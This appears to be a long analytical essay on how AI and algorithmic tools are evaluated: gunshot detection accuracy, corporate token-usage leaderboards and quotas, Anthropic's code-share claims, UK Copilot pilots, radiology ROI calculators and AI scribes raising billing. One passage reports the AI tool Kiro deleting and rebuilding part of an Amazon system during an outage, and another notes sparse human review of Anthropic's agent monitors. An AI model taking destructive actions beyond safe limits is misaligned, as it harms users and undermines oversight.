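Gunshot detection costs cities far more than Plainfield paid for its predictions. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts, and locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches each one. A reviewer at the company decides whether it was gunfire before alerting the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, argues that residents don't report most gunfire, so its alerts take officers to shootings they would otherwise have missed.

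Chicago agreed in 2018 to pay $33 million over three years for gunshot detection. In August 2021, the city's inspector general reported on 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. At the contract price, that is roughly $3,400 for each alert with evidence. Police would have learned of some of those shootings from emergency calls anyway, so the cost of each additional shooting detected was higher.

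The company replied that its alerts were 97% accurate, and a consultancy it had hired confirmed the figure. This figure and the inspector general's 9.1% can both be correct because the company and the inspector general treat unknown cases differently. Officers often find nothing at a real shooting, for instance when the gunman has driven off or used a revolver, which does not eject its cartridge cases. The 9.1% does not include these cases. The company counts an alert as wrong only if the customer reports an error, and officers who find an empty street have little reason to file a report.

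Suppose that out of 100 alerts, police find evidence of gunfire after nine and report three as errors. The other 88 are unknown, so the share that were gunfire could be anywhere from 9% to 97%, and the company has published the upper limit.

The inspector general also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. A false alert can therefore harm residents even when it leads to no arrest, and neither percentage reflects that harm.

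The New York police department's contract with the company contained a similar bias. It required the system to detect at least 90% of gunfire, and the company usually met this standard, according to a June 2024 audit by the city's comptroller, Brad Lander. But the standard counted only missed gunfire, not false alerts, so the company could have met it more easily by sending alerts for anything that sounded remotely like a shot. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings. They judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771.

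SoundThinking objected that the auditors had treated unconfirmed alerts as false, and the police department defended the system as a way to reach victims and evidence faster. The company's objection is fair up to a point, but it also means that after years of use the department still did not know what had set off most of its alerts.

A standard that penalises only misses makes some sense to police, because a missed shooting could lead to a death. They wanted a low threshold for face searches for the same reason. Neither the inspector general nor the comptroller reported evidence that officials chose a measure to defend the price, but both cities oversaw an expensive purchase poorly. Chicago extended its contract in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general's report, and New York judged the supplier by a standard that left out most of what mattered. The supplier's motive is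 clearer, because it needs cities to renew their contracts.

Research on ShotSpotter's effects has been less favourable than the company's accuracy figure. Criminologists who studied Kansas City and Chicago found that police recovered more guns or ballistic evidence where they had the sensors, but did not find that fewer people were shot. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used the system's gradual introduction in Chicago to study its effect on responses to other emergencies, which counts of alerts or recovered guns do not measure. Once a district had the system, officers reached the scene of urgent emergency calls almost two minutes later on average, apparently because they were busy with alerts.

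Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against the system, let Chicago's contract end in September 2024, over the objections of many city council members. That December, New York renewed its contract for three years at a cost of about $22 million, although Lander had recommended a fuller evaluation first.

PredPol and HunchLab are no longer sold under those names in 2026, so the old trials are a poor guide to any particular product a police force might buy now. Their business has largely passed to the company that sells ShotSpotter. It bought HunchLab in 2018, and when Geolitica (formerly PredPol) closed at the end of 2023, it hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. The Markup reported that it did not buy Geolitica's crime-prediction code.

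## Usage targets inside companies and AI laboratories

The Los Angeles police counted patrol hours because they could not count the crimes those patrols prevented. Technology companies have the same difficulty with the AI tools they give their own staff. They can count every token an employee uses (a token is the unit of text a model processes, about four characters long), but they cannot measure how much later a project would have finished without AI. Many companies have therefore set usage targets, which either require staff to use a certain amount of AI or publicly rank them by how much they use.

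Terkowitz (2026), one of Amazon's senior engineers, told the company's software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that it is best to measure long-term outcomes, but that these can arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon had sometimes counted inputs instead, such as tokens or the use of AI tools. Terkowitz called these counts "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters.

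Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at close to $700 billion for 2026. Some of these companies also profit when other people use AI. Nearly half of the profit in one of Amazon's earnings reports came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It would be awkward for such a company if its own engineers hardly used the technology.

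### Leaderboards in 2026

At Meta, an employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest AI users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, the top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after a news site revealed it, and Meta said it had not asked the employee to do so. The company kept a separate official dashboard for engineers.

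For *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely asked people at several companies how they had responded to such rankings. An engineer at Microsoft asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, although this was slower, and had it build prototypes of features that nobody intended to develop. The engineer did this to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to win. Salesforce showed its engineers an expected minimum spend of $170 a month across two coding tools. Some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. These accounts come from a handful of people, so they cannot show how common the behaviour was.

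Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on the company's Kiro coding platform. Some employees ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb it, and Amazon withdrew it in May. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said the leaderboard's makers had good intentions but it had created extra costs.

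OpenAI had a leaderboard too, and its top user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Uber's AI spending used up its full 2026 budget in four months. In June the company limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Managers sent mixed messages about whether usage would affect careers. Meta's head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, which appears to refer to results. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Mediaweek relays an employee's account of inflating their usage after a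 reviewer said they were not using AI enough.

It is harder to establish that executives wanted high usage to justify what they had spent. Employees built the leaderboards at Meta and Amazon, and Amazon said it never meant Kirorank to promote use for its own sake. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected a different motive, which was to train the company's next coding model on records of staff using AI. Usage targets also raise costs, as Uber found, which makes the spending harder to justify. High usage can be evidence that staff have adopted a tool, but not that the tool has paid for itself.

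### A quota of 200 queries a month

Anecdotes about wasted tokens don't show how much of the counted usage is waste. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure this share at a Chinese medical device company because they had the text and time of every query.

The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025. It could search technical documents and customer records, and might cut preparation time for a hospital visit from about 50 minutes to 10. Only 14.8% of the staff tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

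By the end of June, 59.1% of the staff had used the assistant at least once. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled towards the end of each month, as people rushed to meet the deadline. Of all queries, 31% either exactly repeated one the same employee had already submitted that month or had nothing to do with work.

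The 31% is a rough estimate of how much of the usage was padding. It could be too high, because some people would ask personal questions even without a usage target, or too low, because unnecessary questions that employees reworded each time would have passed the test for repeats and could have been counted as useful work.

In July, after staff complained that the quota took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100 without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and the branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year and 15 kept enforcing the old target until at least December.

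This confusion made a useful experiment possible. Suppose staff at one branch averaged 90 queries in June and 60 in August, after it had switched, while a branch that kept the old target went from 70 to 68. The first fell by 30 and the second by 2, so the lower target would account for a fall of 28. Gong and colleagues made this comparison across all the branches and months at once with the equation

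Yᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × LowerTargetⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Y is the number of queries from employee i of branch j in month t. α captures lasting differences between employees, and λ captures anything that affected the whole company in a given month. LowerTarget is 1 once the branch has switched and 0 before, so β is the effect of the switch. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target |
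|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (30% of the average) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff | +7% |

About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The fall in useful queries was small and uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from about 12 fewer to 6 more a month. But the fall became larger and marginally significant when Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend, so the lower target may have reduced useful queries. The number of queries with the highest score for relevance to the job still rose by 11.5 per employee.

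The sales result is the most striking but the least certain. It covers more than 500 salespeople but only eight branches, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 14%. The result held up when the researchers dropped any one branch, and sales had not been rising faster in the branches that were about to switch.

The time saved can hardly explain the effect on sales. If each abandoned query had taken two minutes, a salesperson would have gained about an hour a month, well under 1% of their working time. The end-of-month rush may have disrupted sales at a bad moment, or salespeople may have made better use of the queries that remained. Gong and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

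The branches did not switch at random. A branch whose managers acted on an ambiguous memo within weeks may also have been better run in other ways. The model controls for constant differences of this kind, but not for an improvement in management that began in July, when most of the branches that switched did so. Before switching, those branches had also averaged 88 queries per employee, compared with 67 in the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few branches it could still be real.

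### When a target helps

The results at the same company are a good reason not to dismiss targets altogether. Just over half of the staff who had ignored the assistant in March had tried it by the end of June, and some must have discovered that it saved them time. The study cannot prove that the quota caused this increase, because it began everywhere on the same day, but 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April alone. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive.

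In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026), who writes for DORA, a research programme on software teams, says that usage data can identify people with good methods who could teach their colleagues, but thinks the harms of token rankings outweigh this benefit. Shopify tried to keep the benefit without the competition. It renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are building, so anyone who wasted tokens would have to explain why. The company also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, until they confirm that the spending was intentional.

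Amazon has also kept its usage counts, and Terkowitz wrote that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. But busy engineers would use more tokens even if AI did nothing for them, and the correlation should weaken once people start padding their usage, as Goodhart's law predicts. The memo invites engineers to report when AI does not help, as "a finding, not a failing". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo also asks managers to look into the tenth of their staff who use AI least and to check whether the heaviest users produce more. Neely (2026) observes in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that engineers will decide for themselves which of these instructions affects their careers.

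### What the laboratories count

An AI laboratory uses the system it builds, so its usage figures are also advertising for the product. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same filing as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion.

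Analysts read such figures as evidence that the product works. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) treated an earlier version of them, 80% of the code and eight times the output, as strong validation of Anthropic's coding business. A company is legally liable for false statements in a share offering, so the count itself is credible, but it is harder to establish what the count means.

Claude's share of a company's code can rise without anyone writing less by hand. If an engineer types 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%. If Claude adds 900 instead, its share is 90%. In 2024, people wrote almost all of Anthropic's code. If the total volume were 45 times as large, Claude's share would be about 98% even if every engineer typed as much as before. In practice, many type far less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions one engineer who had not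 written a line in five months.

The share also depends on which code counts. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar 90% claim in 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share nearer 50% for code that engineers had merged into the company's shared codebase. Including scripts run once and thrown away brought it closer to 90%. Claude's share of merged code has since passed 80%.

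Anthropic's other figures for 2026 give a more modest picture of the gain:

| When | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Code merged per day by a typical engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Published in June | Median estimate of output in a poll of 130 research staff | About 4 times as much |
| August | Anthropic's judgement of its research speed | Significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast |
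| July to September | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | More than 45 times as much |

The August judgement comes from the company's risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises. It is compatible with the large growth in code. Suppose researchers had spent 40% of their time writing code, and Claude reduced that to nothing. The rest would still take 60% of the original time, so research would go 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. That gain is valuable, and few other companies could show one of that size, but it is a small fraction of the figure given to investors.

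Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August is an attempt to measure the work more directly. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. The share of work led by AI had been below 1% in February. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

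The index therefore uses Claude to measure Claude's own share of the work. A Claude grader might overestimate that share, particularly if the records describe what the AI did in more detail than what a person thought about beforehand. A constant error would affect the level more than the trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss. But the index only measures who did the work, not whether it was good or whether people would have done it faster.

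Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as information for a public that is considering whether to slow AI down, and a high number gives that public more reason for concern. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's business plan as centered on AI that builds better AI, and a high number is good news for investors in such a plan.

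### Perceived and measured speed

Staff estimates like those in Anthropic's poll can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed this in a randomised trial in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one.

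The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR ran a second trial with newer tools from late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks where it would help most. Models have improved considerably since. The gap between developers' estimates and the measured times is still relevant, because a company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them relies on the same kind of estimate.

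### Who reads the code

Another engineer normally has to review code before a company uses it. Suppose a reviewer in 2024 spent 20 minutes a day on a colleague's work. Reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 2 hours 40 minutes a day, and reviewing 45 times as much would take 15 hours. People at a company with that much code must read some of it faster, have software review some of it, or leave some of it unread.

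Anthropic uses automated monitors to oversee its AI agents. According to IT之家, they select about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass roughly the 50 most urgent to people. Automated review can be good and may catch errors that a tired engineer would miss, but people check only about one in 2,000 of the selected transcripts.

Outside the laboratories, the software analytics company Faros AI compared teams in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review took 91% longer and there were 9% more bugs per developer. These are correlations from a company that sells tools for managing such problems. They suggest that review had become a bottleneck, and a manager under pressure to show faster output might want to save time there. However, passing automated tests does not make review unnecessary. In a March 2026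 METR study, maintainers of several open-source projects said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

A usage target could make this worse. Conaway argues that developers rewarded for volume will probably accept poor code without rigorous review, but offers no data. An engineer at Meta told Gergely that some outages there seemed to come from code generated carelessly with AI by people more concerned with quantity than quality.

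Amazon's outages have attracted the most attention. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the AI tool Kiro make changes and it deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon's target at the time was for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. The company blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader access rights than intended and that the interruption affected one service in one region. In March, the newspaper reported that an internal briefing had listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents at Amazon's retail business. Amazon answered that only one of those incidents had involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal page.

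Amazon's explanation of the December outage does not entirely rule out the tool as a cause, since access rights and review are meant to catch mistakes whether a person or a tool makes them. But neither account links an outage to the 80% target, and engineers also caused outages before companies tracked their token use. A company that introduced a target at different times in different teams, as the medical device firm did by accident, could compare each team's review times and defects before and after the target. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

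## Pilots judged by those who want the system

Before buying an AI system, an organisation can run a pilot, a limited trial to find out whether the system is worth its price. A pilot can prevent a bad purchase, but the people who run it are often the ones who want the system.

### From the sales pitch to the contract

In a hypothetical council, the head of digital services wants an AI writing assistant for all 5,000 staff. The vendor promises that it will save 30 minutes a day and supplies a case study from a satisfied customer. Because the vendor chose that customer, the council has a favourable result before it has tested anything.

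The council offers 500 licences to volunteers. Suppose the keenest fifth of its staff would save 30 minutes a day with the assistant, and everyone else would save 10. If all the volunteers come from the keen group, the pilot will find a saving of 30 minutes, but giving everyone a licence would save an average of only

(0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 10) = 14 minutes

It makes sense to include keen users in a pilot because they are good at discovering what a new product can do. But it is a mistake to assume that 5,000 users would get the same results.

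The project team also has to decide what to measure. If it waits until the results are in, it can choose whatever looks best. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement when the assistant does nothing, the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The team that asked for the assistant then writes the report. It can put the satisfaction scores in the summary and the errors in an annex, and councillors with twenty other papers to read may never reach the annex. If they approve the purchase, the vendor offers a discount for a three-year contract. Within a year, staff have built the assistant into their templates and procedures and would need retraining to switch, so an unfavourable evaluation would probably come too late to matter.

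Real purchases can skip some of these steps. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that buying rules much older than AI largely determined which systems a city acquired and who had a say over them. Cities could also acquire AI without a competitive tender, for instance through a small purchase, a free trial or an update to software they already used. In such cases it may be nobody's job to ask for evidence.

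### Two evaluations of the same trial

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants in 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average time saving of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, had 1,000 licences (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity.

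| | Across government | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses | 7,115 to a survey | 300 diaries |
| How staff reported time | One estimate of their usual daily saving | Each task in one week, with a guess at the time without Copilot |
| Deduction for wasted or extra work | None | Yes |
| People without Copilot | None | 6 interviewed, 5 given test tasks |

In the cross-government survey, staff estimated the time they saved by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. The 26-minute figure is therefore an average of staff's own estimates, and the people who replied were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the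 previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is pessimistic, but it cannot be ruled out from the survey.

DBT asked for more detail and then corrected the answers. Suppose an official spends half an hour making pictures for a presentation and guesses that the job would have taken two hours without Copilot. The raw saving is an hour and a half. But if the official made the pictures only because Copilot was there, or never used them, DBT counted the half hour as a loss. The correction made a large difference:

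| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

This rule can be too harsh, because some of the extra work may have been worth doing, such as an analysis that an official could never have found time for before.

The two evaluations made nearly the same estimate of time saved, though their verdicts look opposite. Multiplying DBT's corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of such tasks gives about 610 hours a week for the 300 people who kept diaries, or roughly 24 minutes each per working day. Without the deductions, the daily saving would have been close to an hour each. The main difference was that DBT refused to treat saved time as productivity. Some staff told its interviewers that they had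 used the time for more strategic work, and others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

The result from the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) is also weaker than it sounds. The department acknowledged that productivity gains were not a key aim and that it had collected little data on them. The colleagues who had noticed no improvement were a group of six. The evaluation therefore did not show a productivity gain, but it does not prove that Copilot has no effect on productivity. Volunteers were also overrepresented in the diaries, since they held about 70% of the licences but returned 82% of the diaries. However, they were no more satisfied than staff whom DBT had picked at random.

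DBT checked the diaries with a small test in which an analyst scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without it, and did it better. They also made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. Only 11 people took part across four tasks, so one unusually skilled person could have changed any of these results. Still, a survey of time saved alone would have counted the inaccurate slides as a success.

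The government had a stake in a good result. *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reports that the government was aiming for £45 billion a year in public sector productivity savings, with AI central to the plan. The Government Digital Service ran the trial as part of an initiative to increase AI adoption. It acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that it could not identify how staff had spent the time saved. Public statements about the results were less cautious. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the pilot as evidence of significant productivity gains. Microsoft told readers that the 26 minutes meant "more time delivering what matters", which the trial had been unable to establish.

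However, the team that published the more sceptical evaluation also worked for the department that was trying Copilot, but it deducted wasted work and reported bad slides anyway. DBT was still assessing value for money when it published, so neither evaluation compared the benefits with the price of a licence. The Department for Work and Pensions, which also took part in the trial, later surveyed staff without licences for comparison. In 2026 it estimated the saving at about 19 minutes a day, again based on what staff reported.

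### A return from extra scans

An office that saves 26 minutes of an employee's day still pays the same salary, so the saving is hard to find in the accounts. A hospital that earns a fee for each service can also show a return by counting the extra work a system brings in.

In 2024, Prateek Bharadwaj and colleagues published a calculator for hospitals considering a radiology platform from Bayer, the drug and imaging company where Bharadwaj worked on market access. Hall (2024) reports in *AI Radiology ROI Calculator Study Projects 451 Percent ROI Over Five Years* that the platform combined 14 AI applications for brain and chest scans. Over five years, the calculator projected 145 days of saved radiologist time, 470 more diagnoses of bleeding in the skull, 462 follow-up scans and 431 additional hospital stays for stroke. The projected return was 451%, or 791% with a value placed on radiologists'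 time. The number of additional treatments influenced the result most.

These were projections based on published research and expert interviews, and no hospital had measured them. The calculator left out false positives and misses. Hall also gives totals of $3.56 million in revenue and $1.78 million in costs, which would make the return 100%. Either the headline figure depends on something those totals do not include, or one of the figures is wrong.

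The revenue can come from care that patients badly need. Someone with an undetected brain haemorrhage should be in hospital, and a hospital cannot run a system it can't afford. But the accounts do not distinguish between good and bad reasons for a scan. If T patients have a follow-up because of a correct flag and F because of a false positive, and the hospital earns r for each, then with C for the cost of the system

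return = (T + F) × r − C

Suppose a system costs a hospital $300,000 a year and each follow-up brings in $1,500. If the system leads to 100 useful follow-ups and 200 needless ones, the hospital gains $150,000. If a better system led to only the 100 useful ones, the hospital would lose $150,000. The invented benefits agency had the same problem when it booked every refusal as a saving, except that the hospital profits from doing too much rather than too little. The result would be different in the accounts of the insurer, which pays for all 300 follow-ups, or of a hospital on a fixed budget, which would have to fund them itself.

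Other vendors offer similar tools. The radiology company Harrison.ai promotes a value calculator in *Making the Business Case for AI in Radiology*, arguing that boards and finance chiefs want a "defensible return on investment". Independent evidence of economic benefit is scarce. RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* reports on a systematic review led by Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg, which found that only 1% of 1,879 studies of AI in radiology quantified the economic outcome. Molwitz warned hospitals against relying on vendors' marketing and noted that modelling studies often show lower costs than real-world data. Yet the article also lists software that generates "reimbursable additional imaging" among the clearest cases of economic benefit.

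### AI note-taking and higher bills

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Hospitals first bought scribes mainly to spare doctors paperwork and reduce burnout. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, argue that the business case increasingly depends on revenue. American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, with higher levels for longer or more complex visits. A fuller note can justify a higher level. For an established patient, a level 5 visit earns 2.8 units of work and a level 3 visit earns 1.3. Many doctors' bonuses depend on these units.

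The reported gains vary widely:

| Where the figure comes from | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Riverside Health in Virginia, published by the scribe's vendor, Abridge | 11% more work units |
| A health system using Suki, in a case study that Suki distributes | $1,004 in revenue per provider a month |
| UCSF, comparing doctors who adopted a scribe with those who did not | 5.8% more units, worth $3,044 per doctor a year |
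| An academic network that introduced Abridge in stages | About 20% more work units |

The Suki figure amounts to about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF figure. It also appears outside the vendor's own material, in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which attributes it to "one multihospital health system". Only the reference shows that it comes from a document about Suki's return on investment.

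*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the UCSF estimate and covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors. Doctors who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week and saw 0.8 more patients, and insurers did not refuse more of their claims. UCSF has suggested that the gain could offset the cost of the scribe, but that is doubtful at Medicare's prices. At those prices the gain is worth $3,044 a year if a doctor works all 52 weeks, while a scribe costs $300 to $500 per user a month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year, according to NIHCM, a health care research foundation. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, which might close the gap. Pressure on doctors to see more patients might also close it, but then a tool bought to relieve doctors would add to their work.

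The 20% comes from *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026). Doctors in the study received access at different times and did not know in advance when, which makes it more likely that the scribe caused the change. But the size of the change is uncertain. The paper reports an increase of 35 units a month on an average of 226.8, which is 15%, not the 21% it states. Doctors also had up to six more visits a month and about three more at levels 4 and 5. Six extra visits, three at the level 5 rate and three at the level 3 rate, would add only about 12 units. Procedures, or visits that moved from level 4 to level 5, might account for the rest.

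Aslim and colleagues conclude that the higher levels reflect care that doctors actually delivered. They used data from Abridge's platform and thank the company for administrative support. That doesn't make them wrong, and busy doctors do forget to record things. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a Riverside Health representative likewise argues that coding rose because the notes are "more complete". But if a doctor used to bill a visit at level 3 and now bills an identical visit at level 4, the patient has received no more care than before, even if level 4 was right all along. The extra units then reflect better billing, and calling them productivity is misleading.

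Billing data alone cannot show whether doctors are providing more care, coding the same care more accurately, or exaggerating. Holmgren and colleagues leave the question open. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established patients at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. The study had no comparison group, the period began years before most doctors had a scribe, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems. That may be true of deliberate fraud, but vendors that compete on revenue could all drift towards generous coding without coordinating.

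An independent coder could settle individual cases by listening to the recording and choosing a level without seeing the bill. At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the coder would have to do this within 30 days, before Abridge deletes the recording.

Even accurate coding raises costs for whoever pays. At a Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop in January 2026, insurers described an immediate rise in coding levels when hospitals switched on scribes. Some insurers now lower high-level claims automatically. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began doing this to many claims in October 2025 unless the notes clearly supported the level. Small and rural practices without scribes could then lose income because of a rise in billing they did not cause. Hospitals reject the blame, and the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites evidence that insurers inflate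 diagnoses themselves. A hospital can show a real return on its scribe while the health system as a whole pays more for the same care.

### When developers test their own programmes

Criminologists and medical researchers have studied for much longer whether a programme's results depend on who evaluates them. Petrosino and Soydan (2005), in *The impact of program developers as evaluators on criminal recidivism*, pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to prevent reoffending. The average effect was close to half a standard deviation, which is large for this field, when the evaluators had also developed the programme, and close to zero when they were outsiders.

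The gap is smaller in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks on a study's quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the difference. A company can run a trial well and still help its product by comparing it with a weak alternative or by not publishing a disappointing result.

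*No effects in independent prevention trials* (2009), by the Cambridge criminologist Manuel Eisner, covers two explanations for the gap. On what Eisner called the cynical view, the apparent benefit comes from many small choices developers make in their own favour, such as which outcome to emphasise or which participants to exclude. On the high-fidelity view, the benefit is real, and developers get better results because they deliver the programme properly, with trained and committed staff, while outsiders often test a watered-down version. An ordinary organisation that buys the programme may still not get that benefit.

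Some evidence can help distinguish bias from good delivery. Bias should leave traces, such as a main outcome that differs from the one in the original plan. If good delivery explains the result, outsiders who follow the developer's instructions closely should get nearly the same one. Both can affect the same trial. They are especially hard to separate in a pilot, because a vendor that sends its best engineers for three months improves both the delivery and its sales prospects.

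### What is known for AI

Nobody appears to have pooled evaluations of workplace AI and compared the results by evaluator, as Petrosino and Soydan did for crime programmes. The highest percentage among the scribe figures comes from university economists, so those figures do not show a simple pattern. But company involvement is common. The founders of PredPol helped to run its trial in Los Angeles. Naylor, Wyrtzen and colleagues assessed a product for British hospitals in *The Cost-Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Stroke Imaging*, and three of the four worked for its maker, Brainomix.

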